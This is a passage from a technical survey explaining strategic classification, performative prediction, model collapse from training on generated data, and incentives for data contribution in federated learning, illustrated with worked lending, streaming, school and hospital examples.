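2. Suppose a method takes records and the costs of changing each feature. It returns a rule that produces improvement if one exists, and otherwise reports failure.
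3. Take two variables that are directly linked, such as skill and open-source contributions, without knowing which causes the other. Tell the method that skill is the outcome and that people can change only their contributions. If contributing causes skill, the method finds a rule. If skill causes contributions, it reports failure.
4. Repeating this for every linked pair reveals the direction of every causal link.
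5. Records alone can't reveal all those directions in general, so the method must have had causal knowledge from somewhere else.

Step 3 assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change in the cause raises the effect on average. Under mild conditions, this holds if each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It can fail in other cases. For example, the size of a fair bet affects how much a gambler wins or loses, but changing it doesn't raise the average winnings.

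The argument is about a method that works for every outcome and every set of costs. A lender needs an answer for only one outcome and may already know that paying off debt makes people safer borrowers. Miller and colleagues also say that these are not hardness results in themselves, because nothing prevents a decision-maker from investigating causes.

### Published rules as experiments

One way to investigate causes is to change the rule and see what happens. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives the example of car insurers that charge less to people who have taken a driving course. The course may teach safe driving, or careful people may be more likely to take it. An insurer can test whether the discount works by offering it to a random group of customers and checking whether their accident costs fall.

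Shavit and colleagues assume that outcomes are a linear function of features and that the burden of effort grows with its square. The average outcome then changes in proportion to the weights in the published rule, so the insurer can test one feature at a time, each on a different group. Suppose putting a weight of 1 on the course lowers accident costs by $30 per customer, and putting the same weight on the car's safety rating lowers them by $40. If the squares of the weights may add up to at most 1, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and costs fall by 0.6 × $30 + 0.8 × $40 = $50 per customer. The insurer doesn't need to know why either discount works or observe every cause of the outcome.

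The rule with the best outcomes may not give the most accurate predictions, so the decision-maker may have to choose between better outcomes and better predictions. A teacher, for instance, may care more about getting students to learn than about ranking them correctly. For lenders, experiments are also slow, because it can take a year or two to see who defaults.

*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) uses changes in the decision rule to estimate how each feature affects the outcome. Suppose a college gives its entrance exam more weight, and average exam scores then rise by 10 points and first-year grades by 2 points. Each extra exam point therefore raises grades by 0.2 points, provided the new rule affects grades only through exam scores. The method isn't valid in Shavit and colleagues' model, where one action can also change features that the decision-maker never sees.

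### Getting people to choose the right kind of effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can get people to put their effort where the evaluator wants it. The evaluator sees only the features that the effort produces.

Suppose a student has ten hours. An hour of studying adds 2 points to a test score, and an hour of preparing to cheat adds 3. If the grade depends only on the test, the student will spend all ten hours preparing to cheat. Now suppose the teacher also grades homework, where an hour of studying adds another 2 points and preparing to cheat on the test adds nothing. If the grade is the sum of the two scores, an hour of studying adds 4 points to the grade and an hour of preparing to cheat still adds 3, so the student studies.

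The student might also copy homework answers, gaining 3 homework points an hour. Studying remains the best choice as long as neither score has more than twice the weight of the other.

Kleinberg and Raghavan test whether any rule can make the student study by asking how long it would take to get the same scores in other ways. Replacing one hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. Because the total of 80 minutes is longer than an hour, some choice of weights makes the student study. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, replacing the hour would take only 48 minutes, and the student could use the other 12 to raise the grade further. Then no rule that rewards higher scores, however complicated, could make the student study.

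This is also why linear rules are enough. If the substitute is quicker, every rule that rewards higher scores fails. If it isn't, a theorem about linear programs guarantees that the evaluator can choose weights for the scores so that no activity adds more per hour to the weighted total than studying does. A linear rule with those weights therefore works. The result still holds when effort has diminishing returns, although the right weights may change.

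The teacher has to know how many points each activity earns, which Miller and colleagues regard as a form of causal knowledge, and the student has to understand the grading rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to accept-or-refuse decisions and to people who don't know the exact rule or the exact causal relationships.

### Learning when people really improve

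*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how many records a learner needs if every change people make is real. If the rule rejects someone, they move to any form within reach that it accepts, and their true label becomes the one for that form. The learner makes an error if its decision doesn't match this new label.

In the earlier example, the true cut-off is 600 and anyone can add 40 points. Suppose instead that people who raise their scores to 600 become reliable borrowers. The lender sets its cut-off at the lowest score of any known repayer, say 618. Everyone it approves has at least 618 and repays, and the repayers between 600 and 617 can all reach 618. The lender makes no errors, even though it never learns the true cut-off.

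This works whenever the records include a repayer with a score between 600 and 640. If 5% of applicants are in that range, 59 records are enough with 95% probability. In ordinary PAC learning, no finite number of records would guarantee zero error here.

When people really improve, learning can be easy even if the VC dimension is infinite. If everyone can reach every form, the lender only has to find one repayer and accept that person's exact form. Everyone else then copies it and becomes a repayer. With pure gaming, the same rule would give a loan to every defaulter.

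Real improvement can also make learning harder. Suppose applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those between 1/4 and 3/4 can't move, and they all repay except at a single unknown point b. The others would default, but can move anywhere. The lender's records almost certainly don't include b. If its rule accepts b, everyone who can move may go there and default, which is half the population. If the lender accepts only a small region to avoid b, it refuses repayers who can't move. The expected error is at least 25% with any number of records, whereas in ordinary learning a single wrong point wouldn't matter. (The proof assumes that people choose the worst form the rule accepts, which seems unlikely if they have many to choose from.)

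The cautious learner that resisted clean-label attacks also avoids this problem, for the same classes of rules as before. It approves an applicant only if every rule that fits the records would approve them. Everyone it approves qualifies, so nobody can move to an approved form and then default. It errs only by refusing people who would repay but can't reach an approved form. Up to a constant factor, it needs no more records than ordinary PAC learning, regardless of which moves people can make.

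Attias and colleagues also simulated improvement on three real datasets and a synthetic one. Models penalized more heavily for wrong approvals often started with more errors, but their errors fell quickly as the simulation allowed people to improve more, in some cases to zero.

### When better features only raise the odds

Reaching a score of 640 doesn't guarantee that a borrower will repay. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that someone who moves to 640 becomes as likely to repay as people who already had that score. In its model, the probability of repayment depends on a weighted sum of the features, with no negative weights. Each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit to change, so people who respond work only on the feature that raises their score most for the effort.

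Suppose 50% of borrowers with a score of 600 repay, and 80% of those with a score of 640. If the cut-off is 600, everyone from 560 to 599 moves up to 600, and half of them default. If the cut-off is 640, only 20% of the people who move up to it default. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, with a single feature, the best cut-off is never below the one that ignores people's responses and never above the one that treats all changes as gaming. If the lender can't estimate how outcomes will change, the cut-off that treats all changes as gaming is at least as good as the one that ignores responses. The number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

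They tested their method on four public datasets and a synthetic one. The table shows the error rate, as a percentage, after simulated people responded and their outcomes changed.

| Data | Ordinary rule | Rule for pure gaming | Attias and colleagues' method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 62.4 | 15.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 |
| Home equity credit | 38.9 | 32.5 | 25.7 | 22.0 |
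| Law school | 5.3 | 30.1 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| ACS Income | 40.6 | 19.5 | 36.1 | 6.4 |
| Synthetic | 36.6 | 21.1 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

The new method did best on every dataset except Adult. On the law school data, the rule for pure gaming did far worse than the ordinary rule. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the best possible rules rather than the ones a particular algorithm finds.

The simulation also favours the new method because it generates outcomes using the method's own assumption that every correlation between features and repayment is causal. A borrower who reached 640 by a trick would count as 80% likely to repay, which is the mistake Miller and colleagues warn about.

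### What qualified people pay

Attias and colleagues don't count it as an error when a borrower with a score of 600 has to work for another 18 points to get a loan. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this kind of cost. The social burden of a rule is the average, over people whose true label is positive, of the lowest cost at which each could get accepted:

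B(f) = E[min c(x, z) over all z that f accepts | y = 1].

Suppose repayers are spread evenly over scores from 600 to 799 and each extra point costs $10. A cut-off of 600 costs them nothing. A cut-off of 620 costs an average of $10.50 per repayer, and the cut-off of 640 that defeats gaming in the earlier example costs $41. Raising the cut-off by 40 points instead of 20 roughly quadruples the average cost because more people need extra points and each of them needs more.

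Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally if it always costs more to reach features with a higher probability of repayment and nothing to move to features with a lower one. As the cut-off rises, accuracy improves and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming therefore has a higher burden. Where gaming does little harm, a lower cut-off may be better. Similarly, a university might drop an entrance test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars and hardly improves its decisions.

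### Unequal costs

Suppose a second group of borrowers has the same scores and repays just as reliably, but pays $20 for each extra point. Its burden is twice as high, so the gap between the groups is $10.50 at a cut-off of 620 and $41 at 640. A rule that is more robust to gaming thus widens the gap even when the groups are equally qualified. Many things can make it harder for one group to improve its standing. Milli and colleagues cite evidence that when universities let all new parents stop the tenure clock for a year, the gap in tenure rates between men and women grew, perhaps because men had more time for research that year.

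A gap can also arise when costs are equal, if the qualified members of one group start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 real credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They assumed that raising a score by one point costs everyone the same, and under that assumption a higher cut-off widens the gap in burden between these two groups.

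Unequal costs also lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a loan is worth just over $400, so group A, which pays $10 a point, can add 40 points and group B, which pays $20, can add only 20. The right cut-off is 640 for group A and 620 for group B. With any cut-off in between, the lender approves some defaulters from group A and refuses some repayers from group B. Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan showed in 2019 that this pattern holds generally when one group has higher costs. They also found that subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off.

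For example, suppose there is one person from each group at every score, and the lender loses $1,000 on a default and $1,100 in profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Between 620 and 640, raising the cut-off by one point prevents one default in group A but wrongly refuses one person in group B, so the lender chooses 620. It then offers to pay half of group B's costs of raising their scores. Now both groups can add 40 points, and the lender makes no errors with a cut-off of 640. The subsidy costs the lender $8,200 and prevents $20,000 in defaults.

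| Applicant | Pays before the subsidy (cut-off 620) | Pays after the subsidy (cut-off 640) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, score 590 | $300, and gets the loan | Refused |
| Group A, score 610 | $100 | $300 |
| Group B, score 610 | $200 | $300 |
| Group B, score 620 | Nothing | $200 |

Nobody in either group gains. Group B pays less for each point but has to buy more of them. The subsidy would help group B if the cut-off stayed at 620, but the lender would then also approve group B's defaulters with scores from 580 to 599.

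### Recent proposals and the evidence for them

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, argue that publishing a lender's fairness requirement, such as accepting equal shares of each group, can make the gap between groups larger than it would be with no requirement, because members of the advantaged group may exploit it. If the requirement is kept secret, the lender accepts fewer qualified people. The paper proposes publishing a list of possible requirements without revealing which one is in force, and letting applicants work it out from repeated decisions. However, each attempt may cost an applicant money, so learning the requirement could be hardest for the people who already face the highest costs.

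Equal treatment of groups doesn't guarantee equal treatment of similar individuals. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* that a lender may accept one applicant immediately while another with nearly the same finances has to pay to adapt. They train a classifier on simulated applicants who imitate similar people the lender has accepted.

*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* studies people who can both game and improve, and how to set targets they can reach. It uses real and partly synthetic datasets for this work. It also includes an experiment with human participants, but on a different topic, how parents respond when children are aggressive towards robots and other home devices.

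Most experiments in this area combine real records with simulated responses. They can show how a rule performs if people behave as the model assumes, but not whether the rule would lead anyone to study more or pay off debt. The Kenyan field experiment measured how real people responded to published rules, but it paid them for looking like high earners, not for earning more. Incentives meant to encourage real improvement can also fail. Miller and colleagues cite a 2016 study of employers' rewards for punctuality, which seem likely to raise productivity but apparently did not.

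## Performative prediction: models that change the data they predict

A prediction can change the data even if nobody is trying to manipulate the data. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the chance of a jam on the main road after a concert. If the forecast is 50% or less, most drivers take the main road and it jams. If the forecast is higher, they take the back roads and the main road stays clear. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would therefore both be wrong, even though no driver wants to mislead the app.

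Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the standard definitions for such cases. If θ stands for a model's parameters, the distribution map D gives the distribution D(θ) of features and outcomes that results from deploying that model. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ),

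where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on the data point z. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), so that retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

The jam forecast has an optimum but no stable point. Let the outcome be 1 for a jam and 0 for a clear road, with squared error as the loss. An app that retrains on the previous concert alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1, with an error of 1 each time. The optimum is 0.5, with an error of 0.25. It isn't stable because a forecast of 0.5 causes a jam, and the best forecast for a jam is 1.

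In strategic classification, people's best responses determine the map, and the performatively optimal rule is the one that a lender should publish.

### When retraining settles down

Suppose a streaming service decides how heavily to promote a series. Promotion at level θ costs θ²/2 and brings in zθ, where z is a viewer's interest, so the loss is θ²/2 − zθ. If promotion did not affect interest, the best θ would equal the average of z. But promotion raises interest, and z averages 1 + 0.25θ.

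With no promotion, average interest is 1, so the service retrains and sets θ to 1. That raises average interest to 1.25, so the next θ is 1.25. The one after is 1.3125, and further retraining moves θ towards 4/3. When θ is 4/3, average interest is also 4/3, so retraining no longer changes θ.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way under three conditions. The map must have a limited sensitivity ε, meaning that changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε on average. The loss must be smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most β when the parameters or a data point move by one unit. It must also be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. From any starting point, retraining then converges to a single stable model if

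ε < γ/β.

In the streaming example, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.25. The proof follows two models, θ and θ′, through one round of retraining.

1. Their data distributions are at most ε·‖θ − θ′‖ apart.
2. By smoothness, switching from one distribution to the other changes the gradient of the average loss by at most βε·‖θ − θ′‖.
3. The model retrained on the data from θ′ has a gradient of zero on those data. On the data from θ, its gradient is therefore at most βε·‖θ − θ′‖.
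4. By strong convexity, the gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best model. The two retrained models are therefore at most (εβ/γ)·‖θ − θ′‖ apart.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so all models converge to the same point. In the example, the distance to 4/3 falls by a factor of four each round and is below 0.001 after six rounds.

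If interest averages 1 + 1.2θ instead, retraining takes θ from 0 to 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.368, and it keeps growing. A stable value exists at −5, but each round increases θ's distance from it by 20%.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge even when the feedback is weak. Suppose the loss is zθ, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and z is 0.01 times the deployed θ. If z is positive, the best θ is −1, which makes z negative, so the next θ is 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1, and it would do so with any smaller positive number in place of 0.01.

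*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) found the same threshold, γ/β, for learners that take gradient steps instead of retraining fully. Neural networks generally don't have convex losses, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proved that retraining can converge without convexity under a different assumption about the distribution map.

### Stable models can be far from optimal

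The performative risk in the streaming example is θ²/2 − θ(1 + 0.25θ), or 0.25θ² − θ. It is −8/9 at the stable point, θ = 4/3, and reaches its minimum of −1 at θ = 2. Retraining stops short of 2 because it treats the current level of interest as given and ignores the extra interest that more promotion would create.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. If θ must lie between 0 and 2, L is 2 and the bound is 1, while the actual distance is 2/3.

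When feedback is stronger, the bound allows much larger gaps. Suppose nobody is interested in the series unless the service promotes it, and interest averages 0.6θ. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.6, so θ converges to 0, which means no promotion. The performative risk is now −0.1θ², which is highest at θ = 0. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) used a similar example to show that retraining can converge to the worst possible model whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

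A low performative risk isn't always desirable either. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict which patients will die. A high predicted risk may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Suppose half of a group of patients would survive with treatment and none would survive without it. If a model predicts a 50% risk for each patient and doctors continue treatment, its squared error is 0.25. If a model predicts certain death for everyone and doctors withdraw treatment, its error is zero, so it is both stable and optimal. The loss therefore has to include the harm that predictions cause as well as their errors.

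### Randomising between models

Beyond the threshold, a stable model may exist but be impractical to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This holds even with a quadratic loss and a linear response, as in the streaming example, though the hard cases have many parameters. Any method based on repeated retraining can need exponentially many rounds.

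These obstacles apply to a learner that must settle on one model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, let the learner choose at random from several models for each prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that if an online learner's average regret tends to zero, running it for T rounds and choosing among its T models with equal probability gives a stable mixture. This holds for any distribution map, including a discontinuous one.

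Unlike Stackelberg regret, regret here compares the learner with the best single model on the data that actually occurred. Keeping this regret low therefore leads to stability but does not guarantee optimality.

For example, an app that starts with a forecast of 0 and trains on all past concerts instead of only the last one forecasts 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. Jams occur after every second concert, and the average squared error approaches 0.25. No fixed forecast would have done better on those concerts, so the mixture becomes stable, and here it also approaches the optimum.

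The distance from stability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T with a strongly convex loss, and in proportion to 1/√T with a loss that is only convex. A lender might still object to a mixture, because two identical applicants could get different decisions.

### Finding out how the population responds

A learner can check whether a model is stable by deploying it once, collecting data and seeing whether another model fits the data better. To check whether the model is optimal, the learner has to compare it with every other model, evaluating each on the data it would produce, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. This requires knowing the whole distribution map.

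If the learner understands why people respond, it can simulate their responses, as Björkegren and colleagues did with the costs they measured in Kenya.

Another approach is to assume a simple form for the map and estimate it from a few deployments. In the streaming example, the service could try θ = 0 and θ = 1 and observe average interest of 1 and 1.25. If it assumes a straight line, it can calculate the optimum, 2, without trying it. That calculation could be wrong if interest levels off somewhere between 1 and 2.

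A learner that doesn't assume a form for the map from models to data distributions can search by deploying different models. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the learner sees the entire distribution each deployment produces, as well as the deployed model's loss, so it can calculate how any other model would do on the same data. If it also knows the map's sensitivity, it can bound how much the data would change under that other model, and so rule out some bad models without deploying them.

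Performative prediction is harder when the population's response to a model also depends on its past. The original framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data distribution, regardless of what came before. In the stateful version, the new distribution depends on both the deployed model and the previous distribution.

Suppose viewers' interest moves only halfway towards 1 + 0.25θ each month. Monthly retraining still converges to 4/3, but the distance to 4/3 shrinks by a factor of 0.625 per month instead of 0.25. Short trials also underestimate the effect of θ on interest. If the service raises θ from 0 to 1 for a month, interest rises by 0.125, half of its eventual increase. The service would then calculate the optimum as 1.33 instead of 2. Farina and Perdomo's result extends to populations with memory, and to several companies whose models affect the same people.

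### Predictions that confirm or cancel themselves

Fybish and Susnjak contrast the mortality model, whose predictions are self-fulfilling, with one that predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. Staff follow up with patients whose predicted risk is high, which may prevent their return and so make the prediction self-negating.

When a model's predictions prompt people to prevent the predicted outcome, the model can look less accurate the more useful it is. Suppose 40% of a group of patients would return to the hospital without follow-up and 20% with it, and the hospital follows up anyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%. The first model predicts 40%, so everyone gets follow-up and 20% return. A model retrained on those records predicts 20%, so follow-up stops and the rate goes back to 40%. The hospital could escape this cycle by predicting what would happen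 without follow-up, but only if it had recorded who received it. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that banks could similarly predict a borrower's risk of default at each interest rate.

The two kinds of feedback can also mislead a developer who tests a model on a sample before releasing it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how far the test results can differ from the results after release. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted and the rest of the population does the opposite. For example, drivers in a San Francisco pilot might follow a navigation app's advice while drivers in the wider Bay Area avoid the roads it recommends.

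The bounds require a strongly convex loss and a map with limited sensitivity, but they don't assume a particular form for the response. They get weaker as the share of the sample that reacts increases. Repeated retraining on the same reacting sample can also weaken them, exponentially fast if people react strongly enough.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the bounds by predicting who would stay unemployed among 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3%) had at least one changed feature. With 95% confidence, the loss on the wider population exceeds the loss on the retraining data by at most 0.30. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this, and people's reactions account for the other 0.29. A model that gives everyone a 50% risk has a loss of 0.69, so the guarantee is weak even though few people changed.

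In a second, partly simulated example, they varied the share of people assigned to job training from 1% to 50% and assumed that training always led to a job. The bound guaranteed less about the agency's predictions as the agency assigned more people to training.

The model trained before anyone reacted has the tightest guarantee. Rodemann and colleagues therefore advise keeping that model and using the later data to estimate how many people will respond. However, it can still have a higher performative risk than a retrained model. In the streaming example, the first trained model, θ = 1, has a performative risk of −0.75, compared with −0.89 after repeated retraining.

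### Early warnings in Wisconsin schools

Schools use predictions because they hope to change the outcome. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin ran a system from 2012 to 2023 that estimated each pupil's chance of graduating on time and labelled the risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used records of about 215,000 pupils scored in eighth grade to test whether the labels made a difference.

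The system ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk. But these rates don't show whether the labels helped anyone, because pupils in the three groups differed to begin with.

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to separate the effect of the label from those differences. The system labeled a pupil high-risk if their estimated chance of graduating, plus an error margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. Pupils just above and just below that cutoff were nearly identical apart from their labels, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be an effect of the label.

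| Change of label | Pupils close to the line | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero. Farina and Perdomo cite the study as evidence that graduation rates jump at the line, but it doesn't establish that. In an earlier randomised trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, early-warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades.

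The uncertainty arises partly because a label has an effect only if schools act on it. Wisconsin didn't prescribe what schools should do for high-risk pupils, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. Without those records, it is impossible to tell whether pupils got help that didn't work or got no help.

The feedback into later models was also slow. The state trained new models every year, but only on pupils whose graduation outcomes it already knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and scores were available for only the last three of those five years. Any effect of the early labels would have reached the training data years later, mixed with data from pupils who had no label.

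More accurate predictions might not have helped much. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the available information and another only on school and district information. Of the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61% of the first model's group graduated, compared with 68% of the second's. If extra help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it would do about as much good in either group.

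### Rankings and clicks

The evidence that predictions change behaviour is much stronger for search engines. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the performative power of Google and Bing. A platform's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by switching to another action from a given list. Here the actions were different arrangements of search results, and the behaviour was whether someone clicked the result that would normally come first.

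More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results without drawing attention to the changes. Over five months, it collected data on about 57,000 searches. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes above the results, clicks fell by 66%. The effects on Bing seemed larger, but participants used it too little for precise estimates.

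The arrangement was random for each search, so it must have caused the difference in clicks. The figures are lower bounds on Google's power, since it could rearrange its pages more drastically. But they may not apply exactly to the general public, because the participants were few and had all agreed to install the extension.

The experiment was designed with an antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

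These effects can keep a search engine or recommender that learns from clicks stuck on a worse ranking. Suppose result A would get 100 clicks in first place and result B would get 150, and each would get 42% fewer in second place. If A happens to be first, it gets 100 clicks and B gets 87. A model that ranks by clicks keeps A on top, so the ranking is stable. Putting B first would bring 150 + 58 = 208 clicks instead of 187, but the model never gets data on that order. Occasionally swapping the results at random, or correcting for the effect of position, could reveal the better ranking.

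Recommendations may also change what people like, which no correction for position can undo. The search experiment measured only immediate clicks, so it can't show whether tastes changed. In simulations from 2018, Allison Chaney and colleagues found that recommenders trained on behaviour they had already influenced made users' choices more alike without serving users better.

### Models trained on the output of earlier models

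Generative models create a related loop when they directly produce some of their successors' training data. If all the training data come from the previous model and the data are unlimited, the best fit is the previous model itself. Every model is then performatively stable, however bad, and retraining does not tend to correct errors.

With limited data, errors build up. Take the simplest generative model, a bell curve with a mean and a variance. Each generation draws n points from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood. The points lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is on average (n − 1)/n times the previous one. After t generations, the expected variance is

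(1 − 1/n)^t

times the original. With 100 points per generation, 37% is left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average variance but doesn't prevent the collapse. Suppose the variance is equally likely to rise or fall by 10% in each generation. One rise and one fall multiply it by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the variance typically drifts towards zero. The average stays constant only because a few runs have very large variances.

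If each generation keeps all earlier data and adds 100 new points from the latest model, the new points make up only 1/t of the total by the tth fit, so they can move the mean only 1/t as far. Each fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nt²). These factors approach 1 so quickly that the expected variance never falls below 98.3% of its starting value. The table compares the two approaches for a curve with a starting variance of 1.

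| | Expected variance | Typical error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| After one fit to real data | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| After 100 fits, replacing the data each time | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| After 100 fits, accumulating the data | 0.98 | 0.13 |

Early experiments with larger models followed the same pattern. In a 2024 *Nature* paper on "model collapse", Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned each generation of a language model on text produced by the previous one. Quality declined over the generations, and rare content tended to disappear first. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued the same year that the collapse depended on discarding the old data. They found that accumulating real and generated data avoided it in models of text, images and molecules. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows linearly with the number of generations if new data replace the old, but stays bounded if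 data accumulate.

By 2025 the debate had shifted to how realistic the original set-up was. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that year that several of the most alarming scenarios rest on assumptions that poorly match practice. Farina and Perdomo's 2026 theorem also supports accumulating data, though for populations that react to predictions rather than for generated text. Their method retrains on the entire history of data, which in the jam example produces forecasts close to 1/2 instead of endless swings between 0 and 1.

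Training on everything takes a lot of compute as the data grow, but a random sample can be enough. In the bell-curve example, suppose each generation trains on only 100 points drawn at random from everything collected so far. The expected variance stays above 96% of the original, even though the real data eventually make up a tiny share of the collection.

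## Data holders who decide how much to contribute

A hospital may have too few patients with a disease to train a good model alone, so several hospitals may train one together. Each pays to collect and label its own records, but all of them benefit from the joint model. A hospital may therefore be tempted to free-ride, contributing as few records as it can, or none, while still getting a model that is accurate on its own patients. Unlike the dishonest banks that sent false gradients, a free-rider doesn't want to damage the model.

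Hospitals usually train together through federated learning, which means that, like the banks, they send a server changes to the model instead of records.

### Stable and envy-free contributions

Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab, Richard Lanas Phillips and Han Shao analysed this situation as a game in 2021, in work that also forms a chapter of Shao's thesis. Each hospital chooses how many records to give and has a target accuracy on its own patients. They defined two kinds of equilibrium, both of which require every hospital to meet its target:

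- **Stable:** no hospital could give less, while the others give the same as before, and still meet its target.
- **Envy-free:** no hospital could swap contributions with one that gives less and still meet its target.

Suppose two hospitals each need the equivalent of 100 of their own records. Working alone, they would collect 200 in total. If they share data, and each finds the other's records half as useful as its own, each can contribute about 67, since 67 + 67/2 is about 100. The total falls to about 133, and neither hospital can contribute less without missing its target.

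If each hospital finds the other's records as useful as its own, any split that adds up to 100 records is stable, including one in which one hospital gives all 100 and the other gives none. Only the even split is envy-free, because in any other split the hospital that gives more would rather swap contributions.

An envy-free equilibrium always exists, since all hospitals can give the same large amount. A stable equilibrium exists if more of a hospital's own data raises its accuracy at no less than some minimum rate, and other hospitals' data raises it at no more than some maximum rate. The proof calculates the least each hospital could give in response to the others' current contributions. Under these conditions, this amount changes continuously with the others' contributions, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of contributions that the calculation leaves unchanged.

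There may be no stable equilibrium when hospitals contribute whole records. Suppose a record from hospital A is enough to give A and B a good model, one from B is enough for B and C, and one from C is enough for C and A. At least two hospitals must contribute to satisfy all three. If A and B contribute, B can stop because A's record already serves it. C then lacks a good model and contributes, which allows A to stop, and the cycle continues.

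*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) shows that an equilibrium always exists in its version of the game if participants may choose their contributions at random. In practice, a hospital seems unlikely to choose at random how much data to collect.

### How much data an equilibrium can waste

Suppose a large teaching hospital sees some of every kind of patient, and there are 100 specialist clinics, no two of which treat the same kind. Each of the 101 institutions needs data worth 100 of its own records. To each clinic, a record from the hospital is worth a tenth of one of the clinic's own, and to the hospital, a record from any clinic is worth a tenth of one of the hospital's own.

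The plan that meets everyone's needs with the fewest records is for the teaching hospital to give 1,000 and the clinics none. But the teaching hospital needs only 100 for itself, so it would cut back. In the only stable equilibrium, it gives nothing and every clinic gives 100, for a total of 10,000. That is ten times as many records as in the first plan and only 100 fewer than if everyone had worked alone.

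Shao proves that with k participants the gap can be of order √k, for both stable and envy-free equilibria. The thesis also has a more encouraging result for cases like these, where each record adds a fixed amount to each participant's progress. If every participant has the same target and everyone gives something in the best stable equilibrium, no plan could use less data, as with the two hospitals that give 67 records each.

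An equilibrium can be wasteful even with two hospitals. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, there are two kinds of patient, and each hospital mostly sees a different kind. Suppose that 98% of each hospital's patients are of its usual kind, and that a good model needs at least one record of each kind. Each hospital wants a 95% chance of meeting that requirement. If each gives one record, they have a 96% chance of covering both kinds. If one gives nothing, the other must give 149 records to reach 95%. Both arrangements are equilibria, since the hospital that gives 149 can't give fewer without missing its target. In other cases, even the best equilibrium's total contribution can exceed the minimum by a factor of order log(1/ε), where ε is the error that participants accept.

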